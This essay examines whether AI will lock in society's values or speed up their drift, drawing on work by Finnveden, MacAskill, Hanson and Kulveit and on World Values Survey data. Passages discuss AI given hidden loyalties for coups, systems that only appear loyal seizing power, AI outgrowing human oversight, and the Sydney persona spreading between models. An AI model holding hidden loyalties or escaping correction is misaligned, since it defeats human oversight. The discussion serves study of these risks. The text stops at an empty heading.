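Chatbots that give similar advice may narrow what people think, but they can't make anyone obey. Rulers can, but until now they have needed many people to help them. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, stopped firing on demonstrators and joined them, and the Tsar abdicated within days. In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but the coup collapsed after the commandos they relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

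Refusing an order doesn't always stop it. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the army cleared Tiananmen Square. Even so, every ruler has had to keep enough soldiers, police and officials willing to carry out orders.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that controls the systems may no longer have to win those people over. A head of government could replace his staff with AI loyal only to him. The people who train an army's AI could give it a hidden loyalty, or a company's leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Military AI could also restore the old check on power if its designers made it refuse illegal orders.

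How much a ruler still needs people's cooperation depends on how much work AI can do. A ruler with robot soldiers could still lose to a strike by human power-station workers. The full argument therefore requires AGI that also runs the mines, factories and power grid, which would come much later than AI that can write orders or fly drones.

### Rebellion against a regime that needs nobody

Some rebellions succeed because a state's essential supporters join in or stand aside, as in Petrograd, while others succeed even though those supporters stay loyal. *AGI and Lock-in* treats the two cases separately. Automating the army and the police would prevent the first kind of rebellion, provided that the AI systems really shared the regime's goals. The success of the second kind would then depend on numbers, and a regime that could manufacture loyal AI systems could easily outnumber its human opponents.

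To show that a regime could also watch everyone, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine assigning one loyal AI system to each person. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together may compute about as much as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, constant surveillance would cost roughly $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion a year for eight billion people, which is several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. One decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to between about $15,000 and $300 per person.

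They think a regime would need far less than this. It would have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might have little reason to censor anyone, since hostile opinions are harmless to a government whose supporters are all machines that can't be persuaded to turn against it. A society could then have free speech and lively moral arguments while its guiding values never changed.

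They are less sure about computer security. A hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might be disastrous if a single institution ran everything on similar software. Recent evidence suggests that the skills for such attacks may not stay rare. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings about AI systems that anyone can download, one such model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

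### Keeping a constitution in force

In the central example of *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a hegemon wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand and uphold it. All police and military AI must obey the constitution, stop anyone from building armed systems that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI. MacAskill likens restarting the original AGI in cases of doubt to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

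An AGI of this kind would prevent new generations of judges from reinterpreting the constitution, and it would remove the possibility of armed revolt. People could still have influence if the constitution provided for elections, because the AGI would protect elections as faithfully as it would protect a dictator's rule.

A country could set up such a system within its own borders without ruling the world. The effect would last only if the country later became the dominant world power or kept a stable share of power.

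Two rival powers could also bind themselves with a treaty, if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI would uphold it. Both might want this, because wars and economic conflicts waste resources that they could otherwise share. Verification is the hard part, because engineers would have to read an AGI's goals directly from its weights, which they can't yet do, and inspectors would have to be sure that there were no secret systems. A treaty about borders and weapons would end conquest between the two powers, but their citizens could still move, imitate each other and change their minds.

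The most thorough method in MacAskill's essay is to design the population. He expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. Rulers who designed the population this way would remove several sources of change at once, because newcomers would share the values of the people they replaced and would not want to rebel.

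A free society could lock in its values without a dictator, through millions of well-meant decisions. Parents who sincerely believed in the morality of their time might make sure that their children shared it. People might also learn to edit their own minds. MacAskill imagines a religious believer who makes his faith immune to evidence, or a party loyalist who proves his devotion by making it irrevocable. Once such changes were possible, social pressure could push ordinary people to adopt an unshakeable hatred of whatever their community condemned.

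### Defence dominance in space

Values could also become fixed in a world with several powers, if none of them could conquer another. Past periods when defence was stronger than attack, such as the age of castles or the trench warfare of the First World War, ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. Nuclear weapons also favour defence, because even a much stronger country won't invade if it expects nuclear retaliation.

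In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says it is more likely than not that star systems will be easier to defend than to attack, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to send its forces across many light years, and the defender could probably see them coming long before they arrived. The attacker's information about where its targets were would be years old, so the defender could protect them by moving them unpredictably. A cloud of dust around the star system would make a fast approach very dangerous, since hitting even a speck at close to the speed of light releases enormous energy. The defender could also threaten to destroy everything worth capturing.

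If he is right, whoever first claimed the stars could keep them indefinitely. Groups might take whatever they reached first or buy star systems at auction, and the method chosen would shape the distribution of power for as long as civilisation lasted. Star systems could be claimed early, since MacAskill says the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies.

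MacAskill doesn't count frozen borders as lock-in, because ideas can spread without territory changing hands, as they did among the Soviet elite. People in a galaxy of secure star systems could still send one another messages. Defence dominance removes one kind of competition but not imitation. It would fix values only in combination with something else, such as rulers in every star system who have already settled their own values.

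### How many forces have to go

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate how much of the old instability a regime would have to remove. If four independent forces each have a 10% chance per century of overturning a value system, the system has about a 66% chance of surviving one century (0.9⁴) and a 1.5% chance of surviving ten (0.9⁴⁰).

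| Forces still at work | Years until the chance of survival falls to half | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | about 160 | 1.5% | below one in a billion |
| Three | about 220 | 4% | below one in a billion |
| Two | about 330 | 12% | below one in a billion |
| One | about 660 | 35% | 0.003% |

Removing three of the four forces makes the value system last about four times as long. That would matter a great deal to the people living under it, but the system would still be far from permanent. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total risk of change from all sources would have to be about 0.007% per century, less than a thousandth of what a single force contributes in the example. Lasting that long would require removing nearly every source of change, including any that nobody has thought to list.

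Even risks that people usually ignore would use up this allowance. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century, which is already above the limit. If that risk stayed constant and were the only one, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect the risk to be much lower in a civilisation run by AI. Biological diseases wouldn't affect machines. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust that kills crops, and machines could get through the dark years on nuclear power or stored energy.

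The assumption that the forces are independent can fail in two ways, with opposite consequences. First, the forces might tend to occur together. A great war could bring invasion, the death of a ruler, mass migration and the breakdown of schooling. If all four always occurred in the same centuries, the total risk would be 10% per century instead of 34%, and removing three of them would not reduce it, because the fourth would still occur as often.

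Alternatively, some forces might work only with the help of others. Suppose rebels can win only if a foreign power arms them. A hegemon with no foreign rivals would then be safe from rebellion as well as invasion, even if it did nothing about the rebels. The Soviet Union may have changed through such a combination, since comparison with the West mattered most once new leaders willing to act on it came to power. If most of history's upheavals needed several forces at once, removing one or two could be enough to protect a regime, and the table underestimates its chances of survival. Historians would have to examine many upheavals to find out how often several forces were needed.

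Uncertainty about the risk also raises the chance that a value system will last a very long time. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the total risk will be 10% per century, and a 20% chance that AI will reduce it to 0.001%. Their average estimate is 8% per century, and at that rate a value system would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. But in the low-risk case it has about a 90% chance of lasting that long, so the overall chance is about 18%. A person can therefore think AI will probably leave some strong source of change in place and still take lock-in seriously. People disagree mostly about whether a risk as low as 0.001% per century is possible.

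### Power used to secure more power

The calculation so far assumes that the risk stays the same from one century to the next. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity is that rulers can use each secure spell in power to make the next one longer, so that the risk keeps falling. MacAskill gives the condition under which this could continue for ever. The chance of lasting until year *T* is

S(T) = e^(−H(T))

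where *H*(*T*) is the sum of the risks in every year up to then. If *H* keeps growing without limit, the regime will fall eventually. If *H* never passes some finite limit, there is a real chance that it never falls. That requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years the regime has lasted.

Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in its first ten years. The table compares three cases for the periods that follow. In the first, each period also lasts ten years and carries a 10% risk. In the second, each period lasts twice as long as the one before but still carries a 10% risk in total. In the third, each period lasts twice as long as the one before and carries half its risk.

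| Later spells in power | Lasts about 1,300 years | Lasts about 1.3 million years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years each, 10% risk in each | 0.0002% | practically zero | 0% |
| Doubling in length, 10% risk in each | 48% | 17% | 0% |
| Doubling in length, risk halving each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*. The government is certain to fall eventually, but it has a 17% chance of lasting over a million years, which is long enough to count as lock-in on Finnveden and colleagues' definition. Rulers could therefore fix a society's values for longer than humans have existed without achieving perfect stability, if their yearly risk of losing power keeps falling in this way.

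Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why building stability gradually might be easier than trying to secure everything at the start. A government would spend only enough to feel safe for a few decades, and could meanwhile learn to build more stable AI. A group unsure of its values could first make society stable in other ways, then commit to particular values gradually, over centuries of reflection. Some of the largest costs, such as setting up a system to inspect all important AI, would be one-time.

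Rulers have tried to extend their power step by step throughout history, and none has kept it up for long. The First Emperor of China, who unified the country in 221 BC, expected his dynasty to rule for ten thousand generations, but it fell after fifteen years. He had no machines to preserve his wishes or replace a disloyal general, as AI is supposed to do. The dynasty's fall also shows that a ruler can be very secure one year and have no successors a few years later, and the doubling in the table leaves out such reversals.

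MacAskill suggests that some values may already have begun to escape the forces that kept them open to change. The United States Constitution has preserved liberal ideas in recognisable form for over two centuries, while the country grew into a great power. If America then led the world in AI and built those ideas into lasting institutions, its founders would have influenced the very distant future without having any of the technology that made this possible. The ideas are "recognisable" only on a generous reading, since the original Constitution protected slavery and it took a civil war to remove that protection.

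### Obstacles within the ruling group

A regime can't rely on AI enforcers until somebody knows how to give AI the intended goals. A ruler in a hurry might hand weapons to systems that only appear loyal. He would also have dismissed the officers and officials who could have stopped them, so an AI-assisted coup could make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this would not return the world to ordinary politics. The AI systems would probably rule instead, and their values could last as long as any dictator's. Failure to align AI therefore hinders people who want to lock in their own values more than it hinders lock-in in general.

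The ruling group might also split. Automation makes generals and ministers dispensable, so they have reason to resist it while they still command people. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and putting a copy in every seat of the Politburo and every post in the army and police. But copies of a ruler might each want to be in charge. AI trained to serve a common purpose would avoid this problem, but the group would first have to agree on the purpose, and each member would want to be certain that no other had secretly altered the training.

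MacAskill allows that a dictator who gained sole power could later give it up or reflect at length on his values. He thinks this unlikely, because moral progress often depends on open debate and a dictator need never hear an opposing view. He also expects people who seize that much power to be more narcissistic and manipulative than average, which gives little reason to hope they would hand it back.

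Even a stubborn ruler who lived for thousands of years would still have many opportunities to reconsider, and a small chance of changing his mind each time would add up, as small chances of drift do in an AI system. If he feared this, he could leave the decisions to an AI that he couldn't overrule, or edit his own mind so that he would never want to reconsider. To do either, he would have to prefer his present opinions to anything he might learn later.

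### Rivals and the spread of AI

No human regime could rule out a rival alien civilisation, which might be more powerful than ours when we first met it. Even a more powerful civilisation might change little if attacking occupied star systems is impractical. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. Aliens could therefore end a lock-in, but they are very unlikely to prevent one from lasting millions of years.

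Human rivals are a much nearer obstacle. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead if AI progress becomes explosive, because accelerating growth would turn a small lead into a decisive one. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 about AI hardware points in a different direction from evidence about the models that run on it.

Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. All five companies are American, so the concentration is greater by country than by company. The data don't cover every owner, so the actual shares could differ.

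None of the companies that develop the leading models is clearly ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
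| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the leader, and OpenAI had only about 28% of the five developers' combined total. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which build competing models. So for now, someone trying to take power with one developer's AI might also need the cooperation of the company that owns the machines.

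That could change within a few years. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the top developers were not yet using most of the world's AI computing power, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power was growing faster than the world total and their share might become much larger. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025.

The ability to build capable models has spread. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The leading open-weight model in that comparison came from Moonshot, a Chinese company. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at about three months, and one from October 2026, for cyber abilities alone, put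 it at six or seven. These estimates measure different abilities, so they don't show that the gap is steadily widening.

According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The newsletter cautions that the real gap may differ because standard tests run models without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

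A lag of a few months makes it hard for one company to keep any particular ability to itself, but it is weaker evidence that power will stay dispersed. In Finnveden and colleagues' argument, the dominant regime wins by running far more loyal AI systems than everyone else. A group that downloads an equally capable model can run only as many copies as its chips allow. If the number of systems decides the outcome, the concentration of hardware matters more than how close the models are in ability.

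The value of a four-month lead also depends on the speed of progress. If AI research doubled its output every four months, the leader would always be one doubling ahead, and rivals might tolerate that. If the doubling time shrank to a week, a four-month lead would be about 17 doublings, or a 130,000-fold advantage. Evidence from the past two years doesn't show whether progress will ever become that fast.

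## The case that values will change faster

A burst of AI progress might give one power a decisive lead, but it would also produce inventions, and inventions have often changed what people value. The argument for lock-in relies on inventions eventually running out. Its critics focus on the period before then, when values might change faster than ever, and some doubt that people would have much control over how they change.

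### Inventions that changed values

Most foraging bands that anthropologists have lived with share meat widely and resist anyone who tries to give orders. Farming let people store grain, and whoever controlled the stores could tax, hire and punish. Over several thousand years, many farming societies came to see kings, nobles and slaves as part of the natural order. Storage may have mattered more than farming, because some fishing peoples on the Pacific coast of North America, who dried and stored salmon, also had nobles and slaves.

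Printing spread ideas much faster. Luther's attacks on the Catholic Church after 1517 resembled those of Jan Hus, who was burned as a heretic a century earlier. Hus's movement stayed mostly within Bohemia, but printers in dozens of towns reissued Luther's pamphlets, which reached much of Germany within a few years. The economist Jared Rubin found that towns with a press by 1500 were more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Printers tended to choose busy, literate towns, some of which might have turned Protestant anyway, so the size of printing's effect is uncertain.

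*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology changes moral beliefs. Technology can add options, change the burdens and risks of a decision, make new relationships possible, alter what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift the balance of power between them, or change how they see a situation. The contraceptive pill made sex less risky, for example, and better pistols contributed to the decline of duelling. Both cases come from research by the philosopher Jeroen Hopster and others, summarised by the education writer Stephen Downes. Another case, the plough's influence on the roles of men and women, is less certain, because Conley and Kelly found no significant link between ploughs and women's employment once they allowed for geography.

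AI could work through several of these mechanisms at once. It offers new companions, makes advice almost free, and may weaken workers' bargaining power. But a technology rarely determines which values people adopt. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating in a body whose brain had stopped working, doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was alive. They settled the matter with a new concept, brain death, which is one of the examples in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra. If people came to rely on AI for such concepts too, it would help answer the moral questions it raises.

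### Many inventions in a short time

MacAskill accepts that the upheaval would be enormous. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he mentions persuasive new ideologies among the discoveries that could upset the balance of power during an AI-driven boom.

Suppose that a hundred major inventions remain, and that each has a 2% chance of overturning a society's ruling values. The chance that those values survive all of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, whether the inventions arrive over ten years or a thousand. Faster invention concentrates the same total risk into less time, but it may also make each invention more disruptive, because people have less time to adjust. If the risk per invention rose to 4%, the chance of survival would fall below 2%. Good AI advisers might lower the risk by predicting an invention's effects before its release.

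Values could therefore change very quickly while inventions kept coming and then settle once they ran out. MacAskill thinks the turmoil would give leaders a motive to build surveillance and other controls, at first just to get through it. So evidence that AI is making values change faster would count against the prediction of lock-in only if the changes kept removing whoever was trying to establish control, or if inventions kept coming for much longer than MacAskill expects.

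### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep an AI's values stable, and thinks values change even when no particular invention causes it. In a September 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that in most minds, values are spread across many parts and change when those parts change, rather than sitting in an "isolated unchanging lockbox". Experiments on current AI models support this argument, since narrow training on one subject altered behaviour on many others.

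Hanson thinks the same is true of people. Many who fear that AI will kill humanity told him that human kindness is safe because it is in our DNA, which changes slowly. He replies that most of the values we cherish come from culture, and he gives the Aztecs as an example of people whose values would seem very alien to us. He says values used to change slowly because nearly everything did. But for the past century and a half, the world economy has doubled roughly every twenty years, and youth movements have repeatedly pushed through large cultural changes.

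Youth movements can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations came from living people changing their minds, many of them no longer young. This doesn't weaken his main argument, which requires values to change quickly, no matter who changes first.

In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that competition among cultures used to weed out harmful changes but is now too weak to do so.

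| Condition | About 300 years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, dominated by one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die |
| Surroundings | World population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
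| Attitude to change | Reluctance | Admiration for people who campaign for it |

He calls the result cultural drift. The term is broader than value drift as defined earlier, because people may deliberately choose some of the changes. It excludes technology and business methods, which individual firms can vary on their own and which he thinks are evolving better than ever. He is concerned with norms that are hard to depart from alone, such as how many children people have. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outside reconstruction of a talk he gave in 2024, traces this concern to an analogy with biology, where he thinks selection between species matters more than selection within them.

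Some of the drift is random, but Hanson thinks much of it is a return to the habits of foragers, now that the pressures that created farming societies have eased. His examples are more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and fertility. If this continues, he expects world population and the economy to peak and then decline, while small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, take over within a few centuries. A group of 250,000 that doubled every twenty years would exceed eight billion after three centuries. A reader of Overcoming Bias called this a naive extrapolation that would fail after a few decades. The extrapolation assumes, among other things, that the groups keep both their birth rates and their children while they become a large part of the society around them.

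Commenters on Overcoming Bias also disputed the word "drift". One noted that the changes seem to have a direction, and another thought most of them were a move from irrational norms to rational ones. Hanson objects to the second view because nobody can point to the arguments that changed people's minds and would also have persuaded our ancestors. This is a good challenge to anyone who credits moral philosophy with most of the change. But people can also learn from experience, as many Americans did when they found out that a friend or relative was gay, and that kind of learning would not appear in any written argument.

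### AI as a faster generation

Robin Hanson's *AI is Acceleration*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, extends the argument to machines. Throughout history, descendants have changed their values against their elders' wishes and eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with them. Hanson regards AI systems as our descendants, because people make them and they inherit many human features, and he expects them to do the same sooner.

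How much faster AI values would change depends on the length of a model generation. At the present rate, a company goes through about a dozen models in one human generation. If each new model differed from its predecessor as much as children have differed from their parents, AI values would change about twelve times as fast as human ones. Developers don't have to allow this, because they can retrain a model whose values they dislike. Hanson agrees that people can monitor and correct AI values while people remain in control, but he expects the decisive change to come later, when AI becomes too powerful, fast and opaque to manage.

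Hanson has asked people who worry about AI why they mind this kind of succession less when the descendants are human. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes the main answers from 13 recorded conversations. Some people doubted that AI would be conscious, some thought its values would eventually move much further than human values could, and some objected to the speed. Hanson tested the objection to speed with a poll on X about a technology that would produce human adults in two years instead of twenty and so make social change ten times faster. Only about 14% said they would mind. He concludes that people who object to the speed do so because they believe, without saying it, that biological humans are special.

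The poll is weak evidence for that conclusion. Hanson's followers aren't a representative sample of the public, and their answers about an imaginary device may not show how people would feel if their own grandchildren's values became unrecognisable within a decade. A reader also pointed out that Hanson thinks human culture already changes faster than selection can correct it, which seems hard to reconcile with his lack of concern about faster change.

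His answer is partly that AI might bring selection back. AI workers would compete until they earned only enough to cover their running costs, and wasteful habits would then be fatal. But in *Our Big Oops* he says this would help only if AI systems were free to develop cultures separate from ours. If they all copied the current human elite, they would drift along with it.

Hanson thinks it will be many decades before AI dominates the economy and speeds up the world, because general-purpose technologies usually take decades to have large economic effects. MacAskill cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. Hanson and the forecasters could both be right if AGI arrived in the 2040s and the economy took a long time to absorb it.

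One of the worriers Hanson had listed replied that he was just as pessimistic about human culture, for similar reasons, but expected AI to take power from people too soon for ordinary cultural drift to matter much. He also disputed Hanson's focus on typical AI values, because a faction that wants to destroy humanity has to succeed only once.

### Culture that no longer needs people

Hanson worries that selection among cultures has become too weak. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that selection will continue but that people will no longer do the selecting. They treat beliefs, customs and values as competing for a place in people's minds. Until now, all of these have needed human hosts. Ideas that helped their hosts tended to spread, while ideas that badly harmed their hosts destroyed the communities they depended on. The Shakers, an American religious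 group that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now.

The printing press changed which ideas spread, but people still wrote the books and decided which were worth reading. AI can write a text, choose whom to show it to, summarise it for others and use it to train a new model. If AI systems did most of this, ideas could spread because they were easy for AI to understand and reproduce, regardless of their effect on people, and a creed that ruined its followers might keep spreading after they were gone.

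The best example Kulveit and colleagues give is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the articles became training data. Later models from other companies, including one of Meta's Llama models, could start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues concede that Sydney did little harm. Companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour. The case shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one model to another through public text, but so far people have been able to choose whether it continues.

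In their account, speed is a separate danger even if people remain the audience. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and addictive apps. AI could test variations on a conspiracy theory or an extreme ideology much faster than people could learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, human culture might flourish but become marginal. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share cultural knowledge more widely, yet remain relatively marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, culture would change too quickly for people to follow, or would work against them.

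Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story every feedback loop reinforces the loss of influence and nobody organises effectively against it. He expects strikes, political movements, bans and differences between countries, which might slow the process, reverse it or split it into several paths. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argues that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that competitors would displace anyone who held back. This doesn't establish that resistance would fail. Still, Jedlička's objection makes a smooth loss of influence less likely without ruling out the loss itself, because a long conflict could also end with AI systems in charge.

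Researchers have begun to study parts of the mechanism. Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of "machine culture", in which machines generate, transmit and select ideas and customs, according to *Technohybridism* (2026). The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that recommendation systems already change who learns from whom by reshaping people's social networks.

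*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) combined a simulation with an experiment in which people passed problem-solving strategies to one another. It found that strategies discovered by a machine could last in a human population, but only if people could learn and teach them and could see that they worked. People can quickly see that a better way to solve a puzzle works, but they may never all agree that a new view of duty to one's parents is better. The result is therefore better evidence about skills than about values, which may spread more through fashion, trust and repetition.

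### How values have changed since 1981

The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people around the world since 1981, so it can be used to check how values were changing before chatbots became common. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They scaled the answers to 40 questions from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages were spread.

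The spread increased for 27 of the 40 values. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Most of the increase came from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world over personal freedom and tolerance. Four of the comparisons show different ways this happened.

| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
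|---|---|---|---|
| Share naming obedience as an important quality in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Whether divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Share naming responsibility as an important quality in children | Canada | 53% | 47% |
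| | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |

Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, and Hong Kong overtook Canada on responsibility. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. A widening gap doesn't mean that countries are rejecting one another's values, because some may be following the same path more slowly.

Hong Kong and Canada stayed about equally rich between 2000 and 2020, as income per person in both doubled from around $25,000 to $50,000, so wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which found that values stressing individual freedom had risen in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies. Jackson and Medvedev instead found that these values had stayed roughly stable on average in Asia and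 Africa. The disagreement may come partly from method, because Welzel estimated the results of some missing early surveys by extending later trends backwards.

Values in countries close to each other have become more alike, even as values worldwide have diverged. The link between two countries' distance and the similarity of their values more than doubled, from 0.16 in the first round of surveys to 0.35 in the seventh. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend.

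These results count against Hanson's view that the world is merging into one culture, at least for ordinary people. But his claim is about elites, and national averages don't show them separately. Jackson and Medvedev cite a study that linked education to cultural similarity to the United States, which fits his claim better. A fairer test would compare only the richest and most educated people in each country.

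The survey doesn't show accelerating change either. Divergence has slowed, and across the 33 countries with data for each of the last three decades, values were no more spread out in the 2010s than in the 2000s. But these figures measure gaps between countries, which could stay constant while every country changed quickly in the same direction. The data also stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline for measuring its effects but no evidence of them yet.

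### Fixed, steered and unsteered values

Arguments about lock-in usually concern whether values will keep changing, while arguments about drift usually concern whether people will control how they change. Combining the two distinctions gives three possible futures. Values could stop changing, change with people steering them, or change with little human influence.

Steering here means that what people experience, discuss and choose affects which values come to guide society, even if nobody plans the outcome. American opinion on gay rights changed through campaigns, court cases, politicians changing sides and millions of private conversations. Nobody controlled the whole process, but it would have gone differently if people had reacted differently. Hanson could reply that past change was mostly unsteered too, in the sense that nobody compared the old values with the new and chose between them.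 Steering is therefore a matter of degree, and observers have to look for a decline in it.

| Observation | Values stop changing | People steer the change | Values change without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys of those in power | Answers stay within a narrow range, even after new leaders and inventions | Answers keep moving | Answers keep moving, or AI systems hold the power |
| Timing | Nothing moves much | Public opinion shifts first, and AI systems and institutions follow | AI output shifts first, and people follow or lose their influence |
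| Widespread objection | Has no effect | Changes the direction | Has little effect on the direction |
| Which ideas spread | The official ones | Those people keep after trying them | Those that machines reproduce easily |

No single row is enough. Public opinion could keep changing while the values of the powerful stayed fixed, and surveys of the public alone would miss that lock-in. Timing can mislead because developers adjust models to trends they notice early, which would make the models appear to lead. The response to objections is the most informative row. If many people reject something AI systems are spreading and it fades, as Sydney did, people still have influence.

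Researchers could separate AI's contribution from ordinary change by comparing similar groups that use it to different degrees. Suppose support for some new norm rises by 12 points in ten years among heavy users and by 8 points among people who rarely use AI. The extra 4 points are AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, and people who choose to use AI heavily may differ from those who don't. Randomly giving some people earlier access would solve that problem, but users would still influence the people around them. *Technohybridism* proposes a way to separate AI's contribution from ordinary change in the meanings of words.

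Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite work in which a language model trained on older text predicted the arguments that American partisans would make in later crises. They argue that culture is becoming harder to predict as similar models begin to influence it. If forecasts made from human writing got worse mainly where AI use was heaviest, that would suggest AI was changing the course of opinion, but it wouldn't show whether people could still change it back.

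Asking people after their values have changed whether they approve is the least reliable test, because they will usually judge the change by their new values. Researchers could instead ask people now which changes they would welcome, which they would resist and what evidence would persuade them, then compare the answers with what happens. If the changes people said they would resist happened without any of the evidence they had asked for, that would suggest the change was unsteered, even if people later said they approved.

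## Whether human values should stay open to change

Surveys and experiments may be able to show whether people still steer how their values change, but not whether people should want those values to keep changing. Most people would be glad if slavery could never return, and someone who thought her society had got justice right might want none of its values to change.

### The chance of being wrong

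Nearly every past society held some moral view that most people now reject, and its members were often as sure of that view as of their others. Our society is unlikely to be the first without a serious moral mistake. If a society relies on twenty moral convictions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 36%. Its members could therefore be confident in each conviction and still expect at least one to be wrong.

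MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision of the future, because we know so little about what the best futures are like. He thinks that if civilisation survives this century, its future will probably be less than a tenth as good as it could be. He and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. If the island is small and far away, a crew that ties the wheel in place on the first day will almost certainly miss it.

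This argument doesn't require objective moral truths. Someone who denies that they exist can still worry that the future will go against the values she would hold after careful reflection.

A society that keeps its values open to change can still lock them in later, but it couldn't undo a true lock-in. Waiting is risky, though, because a less careful group might lock in its own values first.

The possibility of error is a reason to want values corrected, not merely changed. If eighteen of twenty convictions are right and one flips at random, it will be a right one nine times out of ten. If all the convictions matter equally, change improves them on average only when more than half of those it overturns are mistaken. So the case for openness depends on people being fairly good at noticing their mistakes.

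### What newcomers see

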